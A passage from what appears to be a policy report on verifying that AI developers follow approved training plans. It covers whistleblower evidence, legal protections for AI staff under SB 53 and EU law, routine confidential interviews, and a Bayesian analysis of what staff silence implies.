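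An older study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), is closer to that situation. It examined 216 alleged frauds by large US companies and found that employees had revealed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

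Training staff to recognise fraud may increase tips less than ACFE suggests. ACFE states that employees at organisations with such training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received it. But 67% of the surveyed organisations provided training, so if they were otherwise similar to the rest, their employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to submit a successful tip.

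Tips also tend to come late. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 12 months, while the example's pretraining takes 64 days, so the developer may have released the model before anyone speaks up. A late tip can still be very useful to an auditor, because it can name a single altered grader that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

### Legal protection for AI staff

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting danger or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, the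 employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. A covered employee's report under the law is exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

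This protection has several gaps for a training audit:

- It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", by the definition on FindLaw. A data engineer who saw the undeclared text in deviation B probably wouldn't qualify. An earlier version of the bill protected all employees.
- Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outside companies may build environments and label data.
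- An outside auditor isn't on the list of people to whom staff can safely report.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deviation C might qualify, but extra tokens probably wouldn't.

Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone with reason to believe their employer is breaking a law or regulation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. But departing from a training plan isn't illegal in itself. A law that required approved plans would solve much of this problem, because staff could then report a deviation as a legal violation.

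The EU's protection is broader in some ways. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025, and the directive has covered such reports since August 2026. A deviation from the approved plan would still have to breach the Act to qualify, and the directive offers little help to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

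In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 the bill was still in committee in the Senate. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Contracts can keep people silent even where the law would protect them for speaking. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from approaching the government. OpenAI used to tell departing staff that they could lose their vested shares if they didn't sign an agreement never to criticise the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024 after Vox reported them. SB 53 now forbids contracts that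 block protected reports, but an employee who has signed a broad agreement may not know which reports are protected. The plan should require the developer to tell all staff in writing that they may speak to the auditor about the run.

### Routine confidential interviews

An auditor can interview staff routinely instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Staff answer these questions as part of their job, so talking to the auditor doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less certain, but they count the two methods as separate layers of evidence, so one may work where the other fails. The papers differ partly because nobody has tested either method on AI developers.

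The auditor should choose whom to interview, using the job scheduler and access logs to find the people who launched jobs or opened files. Managers and company lawyers should not attend the interviews. The questions should be specific, such as "Did you load any checkpoint before the first step?" If every interviewee gets the same questions, the auditor can compare the answers for contradictions. The auditor should interview enough people that the company can't work out who disclosed a problem.

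Suppose 10 of 200 staff know about a deviation and the auditor interviews 40 at random. The auditor has about a 90% chance of interviewing at least one of the 10. If each of them has a 50% chance of telling the truth, the chance of hearing about the deviation falls to about 65%. If only three people know, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is 49%, so the auditor should also select people by role.

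Federal law would punish a deliberate lie to a government interviewer even without an oath. Private auditors don't have that legal protection, so the company should at least make honest answers a condition of employment and promise not to punish anyone for giving them.

### How much silence is worth

Often the auditor will hear of no problems. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that the run deviated from its plan, and that 50 staff would know if it had. Also suppose that nobody would report a deviation that hadn't happened. If *P* is the initial probability of a deviation and *S* is the chance that all 50 would stay silent about one, Bayes' rule gives the probability after silence:

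P × S / (P × S + 1 − P)

If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting, *S* is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, and the chance of a deviation falls from 10% to 0.8%. At 20% each, *S* is 0.0014%, and the chance of a deviation falls to about one in 630,000.

Those results depend heavily on each person deciding independently whether to speak up. Colleagues may all fear the same manager, own the same shares or accept the explanation that the reviewer had approved the change. The table shows one case in which a shared influence like these has a 30% chance of silencing everyone, and another in which all 50 people always make the same choice.

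| How staff decide | Chance of a deviation after silence, at 5% each | At 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 0.00016% |
| Independently, but with a 30% chance that something silences everyone | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| All 50 as one | 9.5% | 8.2% |

With a 30% chance of shared silence, *S* can't fall below 30% however many people know, so even 500 informed staff would leave the chance of a deviation at about 3.2%. If all 50 always make the same choice, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's. If only three people knew and each would independently report with a probability of 20%, silence would lower the chance of a deviation from 10% to only 5.4%. Silence wouldn't lower the chance of deviation E at all, because nobody knows about it at first.

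An auditor can check for conditions that might keep all staff silent, such as standard contracts that discourage reports or a reporting channel that staff don't know exists. If the channel received no complaints of any kind during a long run, it probably isn't working, because large projects produce complaints. Interviews with former employees can also help, since they no longer have a manager to fear, though they may still own shares in the company.
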